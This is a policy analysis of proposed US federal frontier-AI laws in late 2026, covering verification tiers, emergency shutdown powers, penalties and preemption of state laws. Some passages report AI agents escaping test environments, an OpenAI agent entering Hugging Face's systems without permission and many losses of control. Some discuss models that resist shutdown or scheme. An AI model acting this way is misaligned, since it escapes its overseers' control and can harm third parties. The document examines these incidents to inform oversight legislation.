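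The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the new bill, says the draft drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed but judged the draft harmful overall because it would override state laws.

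The sponsors made several changes in the seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill. The draft's rules on audits and verification would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), while the July bill has no expiry date. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The verification requirement also became narrower. The June draft would have required every large developer to have a licensed verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

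The July text has three tiers, and each higher tier must also meet the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Size over the last three years | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (Developer B) | Any | A report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer (Developer A) | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | A safety framework that meets federal minimums, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
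| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | A licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

The registry would probably not cover Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, although the LessWrong post predicts that it would provide information about the laboratory. A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large, so a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier and out of the registry, however much it spent.

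Two of the rules would fix weaknesses in California's SB 53. The first would require companies to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, and any unauthorized access to its weights. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, OpenAI would probably have had to report every case that involved a frontier model. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies would argue about the less dramatic cases.

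A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law with vague promises. The Under Secretary could also raise the bill's compute and money thresholds but not lower them. Ruling out lower thresholds is a mistake, because algorithms improve every year and an equally dangerous model then takes less compute and money to build.

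Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with perhaps $1 million in California.

Most duties would start after a delay. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, frameworks would be due on 1 March 2028. Verification would start a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on work, so probably not before late 2028. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power would have no such delay.

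Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The tiers put the most expensive duty on the companies that can best afford it. But no licensed verifier would examine Developer A's model, even though it was trained with more computation than the bill's threshold.

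The requirements above come from the July text. Trahan is preparing a version that would require developers to report more kinds of incident and follow new disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast reports that she released a summary on 19 November but not the full text.

### What counts as acceptable risk

A licensed verifier would have to decide whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text, posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The phrase also appeared in the June draft, according to a summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

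In the simplest reading, this compares two expected values. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year, and the only danger is that it helps someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.2 million, so the pandemic would cost $13.2 trillion.

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected harm | Do $5 billion of benefits outweigh it? |
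|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $13.2 billion | No |
| 1 in 2,640 | $5 billion | Just about equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | Yes |

The answer depends on whether the chance is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and no existing test can distinguish the two. An evaluator can measure how much a model helps a student with a harmless stand-in task. To turn that measurement into a yearly probability, the evaluator has to guess how many people want to start a pandemic, how many would use this model and how often they would fail for other reasons.

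The benefits are also uncertain, and most of the evidence about them would come from the developer. The definition doesn't specify whose benefits count. They might include the company's profits, or only its customers' gains. If they also include hoped-for future benefits, such as a cure for a disease, an optimistic enough forecast could justify almost any risk.

The developer would make the first judgment when it decides whether to release the model. The verifier would then assess the developer's safeguards, using benchmarks and methods the verifier proposed in its license application. The Under Secretary would approve those methods and could order an extra assessment, but wouldn't have to approve any model. The verifier would report on a schedule, so a developer could release a new model between reports.

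A finding that safeguards are inadequate would start a series of deadlines:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary with a redacted copy of the report.

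The bill penalizes a developer that refuses access, misses these steps or misrepresents the facts in its response to the Under Secretary. It doesn't list failing to reach an acceptable level of risk as a violation, so a developer could publish a report that called its safeguards inadequate, meet every deadline and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap, but it's unclear from the text whether breaking those rules would bring a fine. If the verifier believed the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

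The verifier risks more than the developer. It must lose its license if the models it has verified fall short, unless it had identified the failure, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This gives it a strong reason to record every doubt. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms would take the work without that protection, since one verdict could bankrupt them, but it makes the threat of losing the license the main check on a careless verifier.

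The definition is vague but defensible. A law that allowed no catastrophic risk would prohibit every capable model, including those that find software flaws before criminals do. Drug regulators routinely weigh benefits against risks. The bill would at least require someone to make that comparison in writing, and the word "ensure" would let a strict verifier insist on a wide margin of safety.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model, while a patient who takes a risky drug usually gets the benefit as well. Second, the developer would choose a private firm to do the judging, whereas a public agency judges a drug's trial data before anyone can buy it.

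The definition also compares the wrong quantities. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits and $4 billion of expected harm, and a $10 million safeguard would cut the harm to $1 billion. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed its risks. Under the usual American test of negligence, which Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Omitting this safeguard would be grossly careless by that test. Congress could fix the definition by requiring developers to take every precaution worth its cost and still show that benefits exceed the remaining risk.

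### The SAFE AI Act and the kill switch

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, the Republican of the three, says it would also have outsiders check the companies' work.

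Jacobs defends the bill by saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." That is hard to dispute after the summer's escapes from test environments. Deciding who may declare an emergency and on what evidence is difficult, and the sponsors are still collecting advice on the text, so it is too early to call the bill stricter or weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Sources differ on what would trigger this power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) refers to systems that "could cause catastrophic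 harm", while Crowell & Moring say the power applies when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which would mean the order came only after the harm had occurred.

Most of the other bills also depend on a working off switch. An order to suspend a model does little good if the developer can't find all the servers where its agents are running.

### A duty of care

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a broader bill in the Senate. The bill would include a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged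 unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

A duty of care would cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress voted. It would also apply to the quality of a company's safeguards, whereas the FRONTIER Act's fines mostly punish missing paperwork and broken promises. The drawback is that developers would learn exactly what the duty required only when an agency or a court ruled on a particular case. In the example of the $10 million safeguard, though, most companies could tell what the duty required without a ruling.

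The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. ARI, the advocacy group, supports her side by arguing that an independent private industry of AI assessors doesn't exist yet and will take time to build. It proposes that the government do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. This makes more sense than the FRONTIER Act's schedule, under which verification can't begin until a qualified firm appears.

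### Compulsory federal testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the government in charge of testing from the start. Within 90 days, the Energy Department would have to launch standardized evaluations, some of them classified, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists the dangers the department would look for, including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

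A developer that did not comply with the program could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. Release would depend on cooperation rather than a passing score, so a developer whose model did badly could apparently still release it.

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would also require the Energy Department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. This is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody yet knows what a license should require, because the department would collect the evidence first. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has people who can handle secret information about weapons.

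Its weak point is the list of dangers, which also includes serious erosion of civil liberties and of competition. A laboratory can't measure either by prompting a model before release, because both depend on who uses the model and how.

A draft national AI law from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a similar evaluation program. The program is one part of a 17-title package that also covers chatbots and federal agencies' own use of AI, so disputes over unrelated subjects could keep it from passing.

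### A ban and a pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would ban the release of superintelligence and impose a pause until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down.

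The argument for a ban is that every other power in these bills depends on the developer being able to turn the model off. If a system can resist shutdown, a fine or a court order comes too late, so under this argument the law has to prevent anyone from building it. The bill's supporters can think this outcome is unlikely and still favor a ban, as long as they believe it is possible and irreversible.

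The definition is harder to defend, because a model that meets only one of its criteria might already be on sale. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission in July, and coding assistants already speed up AI research. A model that met all the criteria would be far more alarming, so it matters a great deal how many the bill requires. Critics can also argue that a pause in one country would let developers elsewhere take the lead. Nobody can say how long the pause would last, because Congress would have to create the agency first.

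Representative Ro Khanna, a cosponsor, plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill would impose criminal penalties on company employees who release unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

### Three ways to stop a model

The bills provide two main ways to stop a model: a court order and an emergency order from an agency. None of the proposals sets up a complete system for approving models before release, but the Hawley-Blumenthal plan could lead to one, and the Senate draft's power to block releases comes close.

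Suppose an outside evaluator tests a model that Developer A hopes to release in two weeks. With its safeguards off, the model helps a moderately skilled hacker write a program that can shut down hospital networks, which would normally take an expert team months. The hacker directs every step, and there is no sign that any criminal has access to the model.

| | Court order | Emergency order | Approval before release |
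|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | A future licensing law |
| Who decides first | A federal judge | The Secretary of Commerce | The regulator |
| What they must find | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | That the model is safe enough |
| The model in the meantime | Developer A may release it | Suspended as soon as A receives the order | Unreleased |
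| A's first chance to go to court | Before the model stops | After a final order, up to 45 days later | After a refusal |

If Anthropic's draft covered Developer A, the evaluator would have to decide whether it had found an imminent risk and, if so, report it to Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge that there was an imminent risk of an attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The evaluator knows what the model can do but not who will use it, and Developer A would reply that the public version refuses to help with such attacks. Unless the evaluator had also bypassed the safeguards, the judge would probably rule against Commerce, and no other federal agency could act.

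The Secretary of Commerce would have an easier case for an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act counts help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, even if a human directs the attack. It also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the attack could be years away. A court might give the word "imminent" more weight.

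The Secretary may not learn of the finding in time. Developer A is too small to need a licensed verifier, so nobody would have to refer the case within 72 hours. A dangerous test result is not a critical safety incident either, because the model has not escaped, deceived anyone or done any harm. Developer A would have to disclose the assessment in its release report, but could publish that report on the day of release.

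If the evaluator telephoned Commerce, events could move quickly:

1. The Secretary gives A notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, and then issues a provisional order. It takes effect when A receives it.
2. A has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence, but a hearing officer whom the Secretary picks may preside.
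3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
4. A can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court may overturn it if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary could issue a narrow order, for example one that forbids public release until A blocks requests for attack software but lets A keep using the model to find flaws in its own products. The order would also cover modified copies and later models trained largely on this one's outputs, so A could not avoid it through distillation. Breaking the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, which at the maximum would equal A's annual revenue in 70 days. A person who willfully broke it could go to prison for up to 10 years.

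**Approval.** Under a licensing law, A would have to send the regulator the evaluator's report and wait for approval before release. The regulator would not need to prove that an attack was coming. It might refuse general release but approve the model for hospitals and security firms, which could use the same skill to find and repair their own weaknesses. It would need to limit how much help a model may give attackers, and if it set that limit too low, it would keep a useful defensive tool from the people who most need it. Approval before release also would not cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

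Each power has a different weakness. The court best protects a company from an official who wants to punish it, which is a realistic concern after the June suspension. But a judge needs proof of an approaching disaster, and with AI that proof may not be available until the disaster happens. The Secretary can act on less evidence, but A could lose its launch and have to wait up to 45 days to bring anything other than a constitutional claim in court. Only approval works reliably when a developer plans to publish the weights, because an order issued after publication can't recall the copies.

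The emergency order is the best of the three for a finding like this one while tests are too immature to support a license, but it needs two changes. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, should have to report a dangerous test result to Commerce before release, and a judge should review a provisional order within days. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes an emergency power "subject to prompt judicial review", and 45 days is not prompt for a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

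The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would each make its own procedure the only way the federal government could stop a model on these grounds, and the FRONTIER Act would apply this limit to the president too. That would prevent another improvised suspension like the one in June, unless an official cited some other reason, such as export controls. The developer would then have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

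Under Warner's bill, by contrast, the NSA would probably discover the hacking ability itself within its 21 days and could warn the hospitals, but Developer A could release the model on schedule.

### Penalties and prospects

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | None | Signed 29 September |
| Secure AI Act | None | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced July |
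| Anthropic's draft | Court order at Commerce's request | None named in press reports | Private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce's emergency order | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for breaking an order | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power | Civil penalties | Outline only |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government may block a release | None named in press reports | No published text by mid-September |
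| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No release without compliance | At least $1 million a day | Introduced 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban and pause | None named in Crowell & Moring's summary | Introduced in both houses in September |

Any bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends. Democrats will then hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they led the Senate talks.

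Those majorities are not large enough to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives. Any law will therefore need Republican votes and probably the signature of President Trump, who, CNA reports, has dismissed those who want to slow AI down as "negative forces". The superintelligence ban has little chance of getting either. An emergency power has a better chance, because the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act all include one and have sponsors from both parties.

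## Dividing authority between Congress and the states

Any federal AI law will also have to settle what happens to existing state laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can leave judges to find the conflicts case by case, or it can specify in the law which kinds of state law it overrides, an approach called *express preemption*.

The clause also decides whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, like the federal minimum wage.

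Congress could also bar state rules without adopting any of its own. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* reports that Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Bullock says the ban would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

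### The June draft and the meaning of "development"

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June was narrower. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still have applied general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulated models once they were in use.

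The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) claimed that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also named two California laws that the draft would at least partly preempt: AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated media. Roll Call pointed out that the draft doesn't distinguish "federalizing" a law from preempting it. Either way, the state's own statute no longer applies, although state attorneys general could have enforced the federal version.

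Much depended on how the draft separated development from use. According to Bullock, it defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so he had to predict how judges would read it. He expects them to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

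Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. This looks like a rule about use, and it probably is one if a company can comply by adding a filter. But if only retraining the model works, a judge could decide that the state is regulating development. Whether the statute is valid might then depend on how good filters are that year.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced in July, mostly avoids this problem. Its section 9 displaces state law only on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The table compares section 9 with the clause in the June draft. The entries for the June draft are based on Trahan's office and Bullock, and those for section 9 are based on a reading of the bill's text.

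| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Most duties fall | Most duties fall |
| California's training-data summaries | Falls | Probably stands, since the summaries mostly don't concern catastrophic risk |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly falls | Stands |
| Chatbot safety laws for children, such as Idaho's | Unclear | Mostly stands |
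| Colorado's replacement AI law | Almost certainly falls | Probably stands |

### What section 9 would and wouldn't stop

Section 9 shields more parties from state law than the act regulates, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as matching preemption to the subjects that the act itself regulates. In the bill text her office posted, the act's duties apply to frontier developers, but section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Developer A's 40-billion-parameter distilled model is below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so A would have no federal duty to assess the model's catastrophic risk, and no state could require A to publish or report anything about that risk. As algorithms improve, more dangerous models will fall into this gap.

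The part on incident reporting is broader still, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they are catastrophic. A state might be unable to require the developer of a medical model to report dangerous misdiagnoses, unless the duty came from a general law that also applied to other medical products.

Section 9 also bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations". California could argue that its duties under SB 53 are not new, because they took effect in 2026. The argument would probably fail, since the clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws and Trahan's office says it targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Congress could prevent a lawsuit over this by deleting "new" from the clause.

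Section 9 would block measures that California's government recommended in November. The state couldn't require more incident reports, independent testing, or disclosure of the computing power that companies use to automate AI research, and it couldn't adopt a licensing scheme based on outside assessment. But Section 9 doesn't mention emergency shutdowns, and the rule that makes the Commerce Department's procedure exclusive binds only federal officials. Oddly, California could therefore argue that it may order a model offline even though it may not require a report on it. A judge might still find that such an order conflicts with the federal procedure.

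General laws would survive. California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because the suit relies on older laws that don't target AI developers. Whistleblower protection is also outside the three subjects, which matters because the bill gives employees no way of their own to report violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes this omission.

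Timing is a bigger problem than any of these. The bill gives large developers a year to publish a safety framework, but section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law because it has no starting date of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that enacting preemption before the slower federal rules exist risks "a gap in which operative state law is gone". Section 9 also lacks the June draft's three-year expiry date.

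### Bills that set a floor

Trahan's summary of 19 November takes the opposite approach, calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would do much the same. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the act "a floor – not a ceiling", and its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

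Deciding which law is more protective can be difficult. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 48 hours, but only when somebody is hurt, while federal law allows 72 hours and covers near misses too. The state's deadline is stricter, but its scope is narrower. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a simpler approach that Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, suggested at a December panel. Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary conflict rules to resolve direct disagreements. Under those rules, both laws in the example would normally stand because a developer can obey both.

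Summaries aren't enough to judge the remaining proposals because too much depends on the exact wording. Anthropic's draft bill is private, and the Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Anthropic's proposed limits on which federal officials can stop a model wouldn't by themselves displace a state law.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money for purposes other than building networks from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". That money is part of a $42.5 billion program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

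An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute. To defeat a state law, the task force that the Justice Department set up in January has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and there is no federal statute on the safety of AI models. By May, the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had stalled, along with planned steps by two other agencies, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

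One of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, asked in July for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

The Justice Department joined xAI's court challenge to Colorado's law. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any judge had ruled on the merits, so the case set no precedent. The suits may have hastened the change, though Colorado had already postponed the law once. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the task force would obtain a ruling before Congress wrote a statute. Colorado's attorney general had also threatened to sue over the order.

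In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for the power that the order lacked. Its framework said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not penalize developers for what other people unlawfully do with their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The limit on penalties could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, because if a customer used a model to build a weapon, a state might be unable to penalize the developer for selling it without safeguards. The framework would let states keep their general consumer and fraud laws and their say over where data centers go.

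### The arguments for one national rule

The most common argument for federal preemption is that a "patchwork" of state laws burdens companies. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the December panel that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. He said such conflicts are hardest on small firms, which may leave a state rather than comply.

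There is also a democratic argument for federal authority. If a model trained in California helped someone start a pandemic, people in Ohio would be in as much danger as people in Los Angeles, but they can't vote in California. They would also wait longer for useful models if California's rules delayed them.

Bullock makes the strongest case for federal regulation, based on competence. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards but doesn't expressly empower any agency to write detailed rules. Since developers choose and pay the auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing and enforcing technical rules, and could require more than xAI's "barebones" safety framework, which he says complies with California's law. And if AI becomes a grave security problem within ten years, or possibly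 two, the federal government will have to deal with it, and can't build the necessary expertise in a few months.

That is a good reason for Congress to create a federal regulator, but it doesn't require abolishing the state ones. A federal office would learn just as much from developers' reports if New York also received them. Much also depends on who runs the office. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

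### The arguments for state authority

States have acted much faster than Congress, which has enacted nothing. California enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, and little more than a year after that, its government was recommending a stricter law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objects even to a temporary bar because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to section 9, which has no end date.

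States can also try policies that may not work. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028 and should give Congress useful evidence about auditing, but a ceiling enacted in 2027 would cancel them before they produced any. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law, which is some evidence against the fear that fifty legislatures will each enact an extreme rule.

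State authority also provides a backstop when Congress fails to act. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had protected families and communities for two decades while Congress stalled. Bullock worries most about future state laws. He expects states to pass bills in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, because the risks will be harder to deny. A federal ceiling could lock in rules that Congress chose when it knew less.

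Both sides' positions are less absolute than their slogans. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, which is close to the division in section 9. But he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill requiring safety protocols and incident reports, and section 9 would block much of it.

### How much of a patchwork exists

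For frontier developers, the differences are small. California, New York and Illinois all set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the revenue threshold at $500 million, and their definitions of catastrophic risk use the same figures for casualties and damage. No duty in one of these laws makes it illegal to comply with another, so a company can obey all three by following the strictest rule on each point. Once Developer A complies with California's law, the other two add only this:

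- it must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and to more offices;
- it must describe its framework in detail, to satisfy New York;
- it must file two disclosure statements and pay a share of the two states' costs;
- from 2028, it must hire an auditor every year, to satisfy Illinois.

The audit is a real expense. The rest is minor for a company that spends an average of $400 million a year on models.

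The laws may well diverge. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would add a spending test, Michigan's bill uses costs instead of computation, and California may shorten its deadline to 48 hours. Developer B could then need a safety framework in Michigan but not in New York. Even this would be more of a nuisance than a barrier, because B would probably write one framework and use it everywhere.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for laws on how companies use AI. State rules on chatbots, hiring and age checks differ in substance, and they affect thousands of businesses that will never train a frontier model. But section 9 of the FRONTIER Act leaves nearly all of those rules in place. For example, an employer that ranks job applicants with AI would still have to follow Colorado's law in Colorado. The patchwork argument therefore supports a far broader override of state law than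 the Act contains, and the Senate has already rejected an override of that kind by 98 votes.

### Developer A in 2027

The table assumes that the FRONTIER Act becomes law on 1 March 2027. The "ceiling" column uses the July text, and the "floor" column replaces section 9 with a clause that displaces only weaker state laws.

| | State law alone | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required in California and New York; in Illinois from 2028 | State duties end on 1 March 2027; federal duty by 1 March 2028 | State duties continue, and the federal duty joins them in 2028 |
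| Report at each release | Required in all three states | Federal report only | Federal report, plus any stricter state requirements |
| Incident reports | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California; most kinds require actual harm | 72 hours, to Commerce; includes a loss of control that hurts nobody | The federal report, plus any stricter state rule |
| Outside audit | None until Illinois's duty starts in 2028 | None until the federal duty starts, by 1 March 2028 | Illinois's duty, then the federal one as well |
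| Emergency power to stop the model | None in the three laws | Commerce, from 1 March 2027 | Commerce, plus any power that a state adopts |
| Highest ordinary fine | $1 million to $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Both may apply |

Under state law alone, the public can read A's framework, and California's attorney general can sue if A breaks it. But only A has to test its model, and only to the extent that its framework promises tests. None of the three laws gives an official the power to stop a dangerous release.

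The ceiling would add that power at once, along with reports of near misses, which the state laws mostly lack. For the first year, though, A would have to disclose less than it does now. It could take its framework off its website on 2 March 2027 without breaking any law on frontier AI. The ceiling would do little to improve testing, because A is too small to need a licensed federal verifier and California could no longer require independent tests.

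A ceiling needn't exclude the states from enforcement. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations. But under the Act's rules for the largest developers, a state's suit would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end the state's case.

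A federal floor keeps the most disclosure and lets California add independent testing and its own shutdown power. Developers would have to file some duplicate paperwork, and state and federal officials could give them contradictory orders during an emergency. The larger problem is political, because some supporters of federal rules want them mainly to replace state ones. Bullock describes the June draft as a bargain in which Obernolte accepted serious duties for developers and Trahan accepted broad preemption of state law.

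A better bargain would end each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins, and only for the developers and models that the federal duty covers. Companies would get one rule on each subject, with no gap between the state and federal rules. Bullock calls such a one-to-one exchange "a very reasonable compromise", and ARI accepts narrow preemption if the federal framework is strong. The exchange should expire after a few years, so that Congress has to check whether its rules still fit the technology.

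### Prospects after the November elections

The Democratic majorities elected in November can't pass a law alone. If every Democrat supports a bill, it still needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, 31 Republican representatives.

The president could well veto a bill with strict duties and a federal floor that states could exceed. The White House wants Congress to override state laws and has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June. Democrats have little reason to offer a broad ceiling on state laws instead. Even in June, when they were in the minority, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said that the Obernolte-Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive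 dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

Republicans are divided on preemption, which makes four votes for a floor more plausible than it sounds. Representative Chip Roy, a staunch conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the 2025 attempt, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Narrower wording has also won over some critics. Public Knowledge challenged the preemption clause in June, but by July the sponsors were citing the group's support for the FRONTIER Act in a statement on Capitol Releases.

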